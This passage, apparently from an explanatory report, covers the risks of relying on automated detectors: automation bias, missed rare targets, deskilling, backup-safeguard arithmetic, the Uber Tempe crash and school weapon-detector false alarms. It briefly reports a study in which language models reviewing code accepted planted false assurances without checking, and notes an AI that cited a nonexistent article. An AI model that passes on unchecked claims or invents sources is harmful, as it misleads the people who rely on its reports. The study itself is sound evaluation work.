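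The researchers had first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking the system's work at first, then deciding that it was doing a good job and leaving the task to it. Relying on the system is partly reasonable, since checking everything would cancel the benefit of having it, and several users said they checked more when the stakes were high. Another user had gone back to checking after the AI cited an article that did not exist. But a detector's misses are all silent defects, so its users get no such reminder.

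An inspector's confidence is poor evidence that a human check works. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as something people do rather than feel. An inspector who reports being vigilant may well believe it and still rely too much on the detector. The only way to find out whether the check works is to measure how many of the detector's misses the inspector catches.

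### Rare things are hard to find

People overlook rare things even when no machine is helping them. In an experiment reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Many later experiments have found the same thing. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists findings for road hazards, baggage X-rays, mammograms and skin lesions. The effect can be larger than in the original experiment. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of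 the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some items may have been harder to see than others, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

A good detector makes this problem worse for the inspector who rechecks the welds it passed. In the factory where one weld in 100 is defective, the detector passes about 9,262 of every 10,000 welds, and about five of those are defective. The inspector therefore has to find one defect in about 1,750 welds, instead of one in 100. If engineers halve the detector's miss rate, that becomes one in about 3,500. Nobody measured weld inspectors at that rate in the experiments above, but the trend suggests that they would perform worse.

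Researchers have suggested that people who do not expect to see a target may stop searching too early, or look straight at it and reject it. A more recent explanation is that their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays each. The T was present in 10% of the displays for some people and in 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task or something else.

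People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference between rare and common targets. But mind wandering made people slower to decide that a display had no target, whereas rarity made them faster, so some of the early stopping must have another cause. The volunteers also did the task online on their own computers, where there are plenty of distractions.

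### Skill fades without practice

Bainbridge's best-known argument is that operators can lose the skills they need to take over from an automated process. Unlike the effects described so far, this loss would remain even if they started paying attention again. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching an automated process may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. And because operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than average when they do.

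They also need to know what has been going on. Bainbridge describes operators of manually controlled plants who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency doesn't have that time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

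This problem may have been hard to see in the first automated plants because former manual operators were monitoring them. Bainbridge reports a concern that these plants relied on skills that the next generation of operators would not have. The same could happen in weld inspection. An inspector who learned the trade before the detector arrived has read thousands of ordinary radiographs. A new inspector who sees only the radiographs that set off an alarm gets little practice at finding the faint defects that the detector misses.

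Losing a skill does not always matter. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of mental arithmetic, which people can leave to calculators because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually have minor consequences. Finding cracks is a narrow skill too, but the detector is less reliable than a calculator and a missed crack can have very serious consequences.

The most direct evidence that people lose skill when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out suspected growths at the end of 2021. Doctors then used the AI for only some examinations, so the study could compare examinations done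 without it in the three months before and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study can't establish that the AI caused the six-point fall in three months, because it compared two periods and other things changed between them. The second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 with and without AI compared with 795 before, so the doctors may have been more hurried or more tired. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the AI was introduced,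 which points to some other cause.

Even if the AI was responsible, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Three months of part-time assistance seems unlikely to erase much of a skill built up over 2,000 examinations. A change of habit is more plausible, such as scanning less actively because the AI usually draws a box around anything important. The result is the same for a patient whose doctor is working without the AI that day, but the distinction matters for the remedy because a doctor can drop a habit faster than they can relearn a skill.

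### Why breast screening got better with AI

The largest trial of people working with a detector had a much better result. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every examination, as is usual in Europe. With AI, the software scored each examination for risk, and the riskiest ones went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

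Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, and the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Finding more cancers may not be an improvement, because some of them might never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which come to light between screenings and include those the readers missed. In *The Lancet*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per thousand women. The difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. That range was just good enough to meet the trial's aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not much worse. Screening caught 80.5% of all the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other.

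This is consistent with the colonoscopy study. MASAI measured how well radiologists and software did together, while the colonoscopy study measured how well doctors did without AI once they had got used to it. The same people could easily do better with a tool and worse without it. MASAI did not retest radiologists without the AI after they had been using it.

A radiologist also looks at still images and can go back to them, while a doctor doing a colonoscopy has to steer a camera and watch live video at the same time. The colonoscopy is closer to the conditions under which Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency. MASAI also used the AI to choose which examinations two radiologists would read. Cancers were more common in that group, which should have made them easier to find, according to the research on rare targets. At least one radiologist still read every examination, including the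 ones with low scores.

MASAI is good evidence for using the AI in that arrangement. It is weaker evidence of how often radiologists catch a cancer that the AI has given a low score, because the overall result combines those cases with the far more numerous ones where the AI helped. Skitka's students also did better on average with an aid, even though it led them to miss 41% of the events it failed to announce. MASAI did not test dropping the human reader for low scores, so its result would not justify a hospital in doing so.

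### What reduces the problem, and by how much

Warnings and training are the cheapest remedies, and Skitka tested several of them in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some students were told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, some were told that they must, and some were taught what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

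The explanation reduced errors of commission. Students who received it followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students with the ordinary training. Students ordered to verify followed 3.31 on average, which was not reliably better than the ordinary training, and the "Verify" prompt had no effect. None of these measures reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This is a problem for detectors because a miss can only lead to an error of omission, and a prompt attached to an alarm can't help when no alarm is raised.

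The second person made no difference to either kind of error. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to do, so the experiment tested a busy colleague rather than a dedicated second inspector. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that other experiments on double checking for rare targets have had conflicting results.

Showing people how uncertain an AI is can help if that uncertainty at least partly reflects how likely it is to be wrong. Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions and an AI system's answers. When the answers contained phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, although they still relied on some of the wrong answers. A detector can display its score for the same purpose. But a network can also wrongly score something unfamiliar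 as almost certainly sound, and seeing that score would make an inspector less likely to check.

Another approach is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and similar measures, such as making people wait for the answer, with 199 people. The measures reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. In *Who Goes First?*, a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that those who had to record their own reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

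People should judge each case before seeing the detector's output, because the human check is there to catch the detector's mistakes. But the check is independent only if they commit to that first judgement. Alberdi and colleagues describe how a mammogram reader might decide against recalling a woman on first reading, then wait to see the software's marks before committing to a recall. One remedy is to let either the person or the detector trigger a further examination, so that nobody can cancel a human alarm because the detector did not flag the case, though this produces more false alarms.

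Most of the obvious remedies have not stopped people from missing rare targets more often than common ones. Becker and colleagues list many that failed, including using eye trackers to show people which parts of a display they had not looked at, splitting displays in two, and forcing people to wait before answering. In one experiment, people had to pick out the item that looked most like the target, and the effect vanished. But a screener who did that would pick something out of every bag, and when people then had to say whether the item really was a target, the effect came back.

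The most promising remedy is to insert known targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues had tried earlier. The only one that improved the detection of rare targets was to interrupt the task with bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also raised the number of false alarms.

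Becker and colleagues scattered the known targets through the task instead. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one version, the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T and told the students afterwards where it was, so 25% of the 300 displays had a target. The students found more of the original targets, with hardly any false alarms.

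In a later experiment with 81 students, the targets were the letters T and O, and one of them made up 80% of the inserted targets. Detection of the more common letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Eye tracking in another of the experiments suggested that this was because the inserted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes without making them search more of the display. So an inspector who keeps finding planted cracks may get better at finding cracks but not porosity. Feedback probably helps a little with the less common target, but the evidence is weak.

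Airports already use this method. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a real bag, and the screener learns that it was added after spotting it. American screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take more training. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system had higher detection rates than airports without it, and screeners found the work more engaging. Airports that adopt such a system may differ in other ways, and the performance data are secret, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the inserted images.

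Deciding how many defects to plant is a practical problem. In the weld example, about five defects remain among 9,262 passed welds. Raising the proportion of defects to 1% would mean planting about 88 more, which is feasible if the company has suitable images. Raising it to 10%, which Becker and colleagues count as *rare*, would mean planting over 1,000. No one knows whether the smaller number would help much. Even so, planted defects would show how many the inspector misses, which is information a safety case needs anyway.

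Planted defects would also have to look like the defects that the detector really misses, so an inspector would see each one as a mistake by the detector. Bainbridge thought it would be wrong to add artificial computer failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer. The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues points the other way, since the volunteers who stayed alert were those whose automation kept changing between good and bad performance. A company could address Bainbridge's objection by telling inspectors straight after each planted defect that it was a test. They would then learn that somebody is checking their work, without getting a false idea of how often the detector fails.

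## What happens to backup measures when a detector is counted as perfect?

A hazard gets through a system undetected only if the detector misses it and the backup measure then fails to catch it. With one backup measure, the chance of this is

*P*(undetected) = *m* × *b*,

where *m* is the detector's miss rate and *b* is the chance that the backup fails on a hazard that the detector has missed. Without the backup, the chance would be *m*. The backup therefore stops a share *m* × (1 − *b*) of all real hazards. If a safety case sets *m* to zero, that share is zero whatever the value of *b*, so a brilliant reviewer is worth exactly as much as one who is asleep.

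### How the backup's value disappears

Suppose a system receives 10,000 real hazards, its detector misses 5% of them, and a human reviewer rechecks everything the detector clears. Working alone, the reviewer would miss 10% of hazards. If the reviewer does equally well on the 500 the detector missed, they catch 450 and 50 get through.

If the safety case sets the detector's miss rate to zero, the reviewer adds cost but no calculated benefit, so the ALARP test favours removing the reviewer. Better evidence about the reviewer can't change this, because it only changes *b*. Without the reviewer, 500 hazards get through instead of 50. The safety case doesn't show this tenfold increase, because it calculates the risk as zero with or without the reviewer.

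Leaving "the detector misses a defect" off the list of things that can go wrong has the same effect as writing that the detector is perfect. Adelard recommends analysing the hazards of the whole system before turning to the AI component, which makes that omission easier to notice.

A miss rate of zero can also enter the calculation when someone copies in a perfect test result. The weld network found all 60 defects of one type, but its miss rate for that type could still be as high as 4.9%. Among 10,000 such defects, a reviewer who catches 90% of the misses could therefore stop anywhere from none to about 440. Entering zero assumes there are no misses for the reviewer to catch, which is the least cautious choice.

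A company can also lose its backup measures one at a time, even if it assumes a realistic miss rate for the detector. Suppose that a pressure test follows the reviewer and catches 90% of the hazards that reach it, so that only 5 of the 10,000 get through. Removing either the reviewer or the pressure test lets through 45 more, while removing both lets through 495 more. Someone who values each safeguard on the assumption that the other will remain counts only the 45, and may decide that neither is worth its cost.

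### What dependence does to the numbers

The figure of 50 undetected hazards assumes that the reviewer does no worse on the hazards the detector misses than on hazards in general. In practice, two safeguards often fail on the same cases. This is called dependence, and it makes *b* higher than the reviewer's ordinary miss rate.

One widely used way to allow for this comes from Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Swain and Guttmann completed in 1983. It has five levels of dependence between one human action and the next, each with its own formula. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reproduce the formulas and show that they are all versions of

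*b* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*,

where *k* is the chance of failing at the second action when the first has no influence on it, and *a* is the degree of dependence. Setting *a* to 0 gives independence, and setting it to 1 means that the second action always fails if the first one has. The handbook's levels in between are 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2. For the reviewer, *k* is 10%.

| Dependence | Formula for *b* | Value of *b* | Hazards undetected | Hazards the reviewer catches |
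|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 10% | 50 | 450 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 14.5% | about 73 | about 427 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 22.9% | about 114 | about 386 |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 55% | 275 | 225 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 500 | 0 |

The number of undetected hazards rises more than fivefold between zero and high dependence, although the detector and the reviewer are each as good as before. At high dependence, the reviewer still catches almost half of what the detector misses, but at complete dependence the reviewer catches none of it.

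Yang and Park point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for its dependence levels and recommended revising them when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park began collecting such data from students who operated a simulated nuclear plant. For eight pairs of actions, they estimated degrees of dependence from 20% to 100%, all above the handbook's moderate level of 14%.

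Those estimates are very rough. Each comes from 12 to 16 trials with only one or two joint failures, and no pair without a joint failure is listed, which biases the sample towards dependence. The estimates and the handbook also both cover pairs of human actions, not a machine followed by a person. The table shows how much the result depends on *b*, but a company would have to measure *b* for its own detector and reviewer.

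### Why two checks miss the same hazards

Some hazards are hard for everyone. A faint crack may get past a network and then past a person for the same reason, that it barely shows on the radiograph. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula, which builds on earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee. If the two checks don't influence each other, the chance that both fail is

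average miss rate of the first × average miss rate of the second + covariance.

The covariance measures how much the two miss rates rise and fall together across cases. It is zero if the cases that are hard for one check are no harder than usual for the other. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 hazards are hard to see and the rest are ordinary.

| | Ordinary hazards | Hard hazards | All hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
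| Number | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Detector misses | 180 (2%) | 320 (32%) | 500 (5%) |
| Reviewer alone would miss | 450 (5%) | 550 (55%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Both miss | 9 | 176 | 185 |

The overall miss rates are still 5% and 10%, but 185 hazards now get through instead of 50. Ghanem suggests dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate that independence would predict, which gives 3.7 here. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent. The ratio can fall below 1 if each check tends to catch what the other misses.

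The example also shows why average miss rates can mislead. *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, makes the same point about breast-screening software. If engineers eliminated all misses of ordinary hazards, the detector's miss rate would fall from 5% to 3.2%, but the number of undetected hazards would only fall from 185 to 176. Replacing the reviewer instead with a test that misses 20% of every kind of hazard would reduce the number to 100, even though that test has twice the reviewer's average miss rate. For welds, this is a reason to consider a backup that uses different physics, such as ultrasound, instead of a second look at the same radiograph.

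Programmers also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs written independently from one specification and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Ghanem explains that people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

#### The reviewer has seen the verdict

Automation bias can also raise *b*. In breast screening, *b* is how often a reader misses a cancer that the software missed. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues set out to measure it in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). An earlier British trial had 50 readers and 180 cases, but the software had missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few for a good estimate. The researchers therefore assembled 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of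 which the software had missed.

Twenty readers looked at these cases with the software's marks and recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. They did especially badly on the cancers the software had missed. To test whether the software had misled them or those cancers were hard for anyone to see, the researchers showed the same cases to 19 other readers without the marks. These readers found significantly more of the cancers, and the difference was greatest for the ones the software had missed. So the difficulty of the cases doesn't explain the whole result.

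The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences between the groups. The software also missed two thirds of the cancers in this set, compared with about 30% in the trial, so the 52% is weak evidence of how readers do in a clinic.

Seeing a verdict can also mislead an AI model that replaces the human reviewer. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes that supposedly came from a code-analysis program. Some notes were false assurances that the code contained a protective check, and others were false alarms that reported a check as missing when it was there.

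The study covered 11 model configurations from four vendors. False assurances reduced the share of real flaws that the models found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and sometimes increased it, apparently because the models looked for the missing check and found it. A detector's pass is also an assurance, so a model that reviews passed welds would be exposed to the more harmful of these two errors.

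The models could often have spotted the false assurances. One DeepSeek model disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in only 28%. But when Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it had let false assurances pass mainly because it didn't check them.

Rewording the notes as claims to verify seemed to help a lot at first, but on new code the gain was much smaller and could have been chance. Checking the notes in a separate step, and then showing the model which ones the code contradicted, worked better. When the notes gave false assurances, this check raised the share of flaws that the DeepSeek model found from 54% to 66%. A second model's gain was half as large and could have been chance. Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves, and a reader could refute each one from the code alone,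 so a real tool's mistakes may be harder to catch.

#### The models learned from the same data

Two models that don't share outputs can still miss the same hazard if they were trained on the same data, because both can learn the same labelling mistakes. Buying the second model from another company does not remove this risk if both companies used the same radiographs.

Ghanem describes how this undermines the usual rules for independent checking. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying software and other systems, calls for checkers who are technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Two organisations can meet all three conditions and still use models trained on the same public data. Ghanem cites a study by Goel and colleagues, who found that language models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Crack detectors are much narrower and may not follow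 that trend, but a company can check its own two networks by running both on the same known defects and counting the ones both miss.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car running an experimental driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's own data. The car, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's sensors and software added, was travelling at about 45 mph at night with one operator in the driver's seat. A 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road ahead of it, where there was no crosswalk.

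The sensors picked up the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never as a pedestrian. Each time the category changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Uber had also not designed the software to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

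By then, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. The software first held off braking for one second, because Uber had built in a delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. Even after that it did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it not to if braking could only soften the impact. It sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

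The Volvo had its own forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret signals, and because the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research in Britain recreated the crash on a closed course, using a dummy with a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

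Uber had also reduced the number of people in the car from two to one. Originally, one operator watched the road and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to a single operator, after introducing a tablet that made the recording easier. Uber told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more test cars.

The operator that night had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. A camera inside the car showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding. Uber could have checked how closely its operators watched the road, but it rarely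 reviewed the camera's recordings.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB also found that switching off the Volvo systems without fully replacing them had "removed a layer of safety redundancy", and it made a similar finding about removing the second operator.

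Much of the record suggests that Uber did not think its detector was perfect. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, relied on them to take over in an emergency, and delayed braking because it expected false alarms. The NTSB describes no calculation in which Uber assumed a miss rate of zero. According to the NTSB, Uber gave up two safeguards for practical reasons and then relied heavily on one operator without checking that the operator was watching.

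The chance that a hazard gets past the detector and both backups is the detector's miss rate, times the chance that the Volvo's braking fails after a miss, times the chance that the operator then fails too. Switching off the braking, for whatever reason, sets the second number to one. The operator's failure rate then matters far more, and Uber probably raised it by removing the second operator.

By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had solved the technical obstacles by moving its radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which braking command should take priority. The Volvo systems now stayed on, and each car had two people in it again. British law would have required Uber to ask before the crash whether such changes were reasonably practicable.

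### When removing a check is right

A backup measure can catch real hazards and still do more harm than good. Uber had a reason to worry about running both braking systems together. If their radars interfered with each other, the extra system might cause a crash instead of preventing one. In breast screening, an extra check can lead doctors to recall healthy women, and Alberdi and colleagues note that unnecessary tests and biopsies can contribute to serious psychological and physical harm.

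Having a person reread the welds that the detector passes can also cost more than it saves, even if the calculation uses a realistic miss rate. In the factory where one weld in 100 is defective, only about five of the 9,262 passed welds have a defect. At £350 per image, rereading them all would cost about £3.2 million. Suppose the reader finds 90% of the five defects and each one found saves £94,500, which is the cost of a failure in the earlier example minus the cost of a repair. The total saving is about £425,000, so the rereading costs over seven times as much as it saves. At high dependence between the reader and the detector, it costs about 15 times as much as it saves.

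A company and its regulator could reasonably disagree about whether that cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, especially if a failed weld could kill someone. They could also consider a cheaper measure, such as rereading only the passed welds with the highest defect scores. But if the miss rate is assumed to be zero, rereading passed welds appears to have no benefit, so no cost can be justified.

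The most direct evidence for removing a backup comes from testing it on hazards that the detector has missed. If a reviewer catches none of 60 such hazards, then at 95% confidence they would catch no more than 4.9% of all the detector's misses, or about 25 of the 500 in the first example. Collecting 60 misses from a detector with a 5% miss rate takes about 1,200 real hazards, which is partly why an ordinary trial rarely provides enough. The test should also reproduce normal working conditions, so the reviewer should see the detector's verdict and have their usual other tasks to do.

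A company that wants to replace a safeguard needs to test the old and new ones on the same cases. A similar average miss rate is not enough, because the new safeguard may fail on the same hazards that the detector misses. The NTSB applied a similar standard to Uber when it compared the braking that Uber had switched off with its replacement, and found the replacement weaker in some respects.

Comparing the whole system with and without the check is better still, because it measures both the harm the check causes and the harm it prevents. The Swedish breast-screening trial compared whole systems this way, and its result supported replacing the second radiologist with AI for most examinations. A company without a trial that large could reduce a check in stages and watch the results, as long as it has another way to find the misses.

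A large enough test of the detector alone can also justify removing a backup. If the detector catches all 2,995 real hazards in a test, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 0.1%, or 10 misses per 10,000 hazards. A reviewer who catches 90% of those would prevent at most nine misses. Whether that justifies the reviewer's salary depends on how serious each miss would be, which differs greatly between a small leak and a collapsing bridge.

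## What do false alarms do when real threats are rare?

A gun detector in a school can be very accurate and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm, because almost everything its cameras record is harmless. These false alarms can do harm because people may stop responding to alarms, or someone may treat a false one as real and send armed police.

### Why almost every alarm is false

Suppose one scene in 100,000 contains a gun, and a detector catches 99% of guns but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless scenes. Over ten million scenes, the detector would produce these results.

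| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No gun | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Only 99 of about 10,099 alarms are right, or just under 1%. In general,

*P*(gun, given an alarm) = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)),

where *d* is the probability of detection, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *p* is the prevalence of guns. Catching the last gun would barely change the result, which would go from 0.98% to 0.99%. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one harmless scene in 100,000.

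Whoever receives an alarm should therefore expect it to be false but still check the picture, because the alarm has raised the chance of a gun from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. That chance easily justifies a few seconds of checking, but not sending officers who expect to meet a gunman.

A quick look can do a lot. If a reviewer confirms 95% of the real guns and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms, about 94 real guns and 100 false alarms reach the police, so nearly half of the calls are right. (The 1% may be optimistic, because some of the objects that fool the detector will fool a person too.)

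### Thousands of alerts at the school door

Some real detectors have a far higher false-alarm rate than 0.1%. The city of Baltimore has walk-through scanners made by Evolv at the entrances to 27 high schools. They process 14,000 entries each morning, and roughly 30% trigger alerts, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. That makes about 4,200 alerts a morning, nearly all for things like laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in one school year, and had found one BB gun in the next by the time officials reported to the city council in January 2026. (WCBM's *Baltimore City Schools says AI weapons detection technology only used at school entrances* attributes the entry and alert figures to a pilot programme, so the everyday rate may differ.)

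An alarm that goes off for 30% of harmless entries is very weak evidence of a weapon. Even if the scanner never missed a weapon, an alert would multiply the odds that one is present by only 1/0.3, or about 3.3, compared with 990 for the hypothetical gun detector.

When New York tried an Evolv scanner in subway stations, about 3,000 searches found 12 knives and raised 118 false alarms, according to a report on ArcaMax. About 9% of all alarms were correct, partly because the scanner raised fewer false ones and partly because more people were carrying something for it to detect.

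A Baltimore school official suggested that the scanners deter students from bringing weapons. They may, but the record would look the same if hardly any students had planned to bring one, or if the scanners had missed some. The US Federal Trade Commission acted against Evolv in 2024 over its advertising claims. These false alarms do little harm, since each one means a bag search and a few minutes' delay for a student.

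### The alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's school district, which is separate from the city's, uses a different kind of detector: software from Omnilert that searches the images from thousands of existing security cameras for visible guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that the district's safety staff review each alert and either validate it, which brings in the police, or cancel it. Other staff receive the alerts and cancellations only for their information.

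On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were waiting outside Kenwood High School for a ride home after football practice. Allen had a bag of Doritos. At 7:04 p.m. Omnilert issued an alert. According to the students' legal complaint, as described in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the alert had a 90% confidence rating, and Omnilert's monitoring team had already looked at the image and approved it.

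By 7:06, two district safety officials and a police officer who worked with the schools had reviewed the alert and cancelled it. The system sent a cancellation notice to everyone who had received the alert.

At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. According to the complaint, the principal also sent a screenshot of Allen. School hours were over, so the resource officer called the local precinct. The first officer reached the school at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

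At least six police cars came, according to the complaint. Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no gun. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* quotes the lawsuit's account of one officer's parting words, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem."

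The safety staff got the right answer within about two minutes, but the police still came, 17 minutes after the staff had cancelled the alert. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated why, and The Baltimore Banner reported its findings that November. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone this way could overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal told investigators that they had noticed this text only after speaking to police who had already cleared the school grounds. The lawsuit instead alleges that the principal overrode the cancellation.

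The doubt about the object also seems not to have reached the officers. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, reports that the principal's message warned that the object might not be a weapon. The officers, however, were responding to a report of a person with a weapon.

### What the inspector general found

The district had sent thousands of alerts to its staff since buying the system in 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. The lawsuit concludes from this that more than 99% of alerts were false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. That is probably close to the truth, but a correct alert doesn't always require a call to the police. For example, the software could correctly flag a police officer's own pistol.

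The finding matches the 1% in the calculation above only by coincidence, since that calculation's inputs were invented. But the finding shows that a 90% confidence rating can be far from a 90% chance of a gun.

Omnilert's software may wrongly flag far fewer than 0.1% of harmless scenes. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips for gun*). The district counts 7,000 cameras, so that would be about one per camera every 19 months. Even so, guns are rare enough that false alarms vastly outnumber real ones.

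Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Suppose each recipient has a 1 in 10,000 chance of acting on a cancelled alert by mistake. With 12 false alerts a day and 15 recipients for each, someone would make that mistake about once every eight weeks. This supports the inspector general's recommendation that the district review how many people receive alerts.

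The inspector general also recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everybody sees an alert in the same format, and that executive staff and the police train on the alert procedures twice a year. The district said it had trained administrators before switching the system on, but it had no attendance logs to prove it. It accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators in November 2025. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports another finding, that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

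Many people, including Allen's family, suspected racial bias because all four students are Black. The inspector general found none and concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. Allen's grandfather still disagrees. He has also asked whether the principal would have contacted the police about white students, which an investigation of the software can't answer.

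A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, in the same county. WMAR-2 News reported that staff moved students while officers searched the building, and that the officers found no weapon.

### The company's position and the lawsuit

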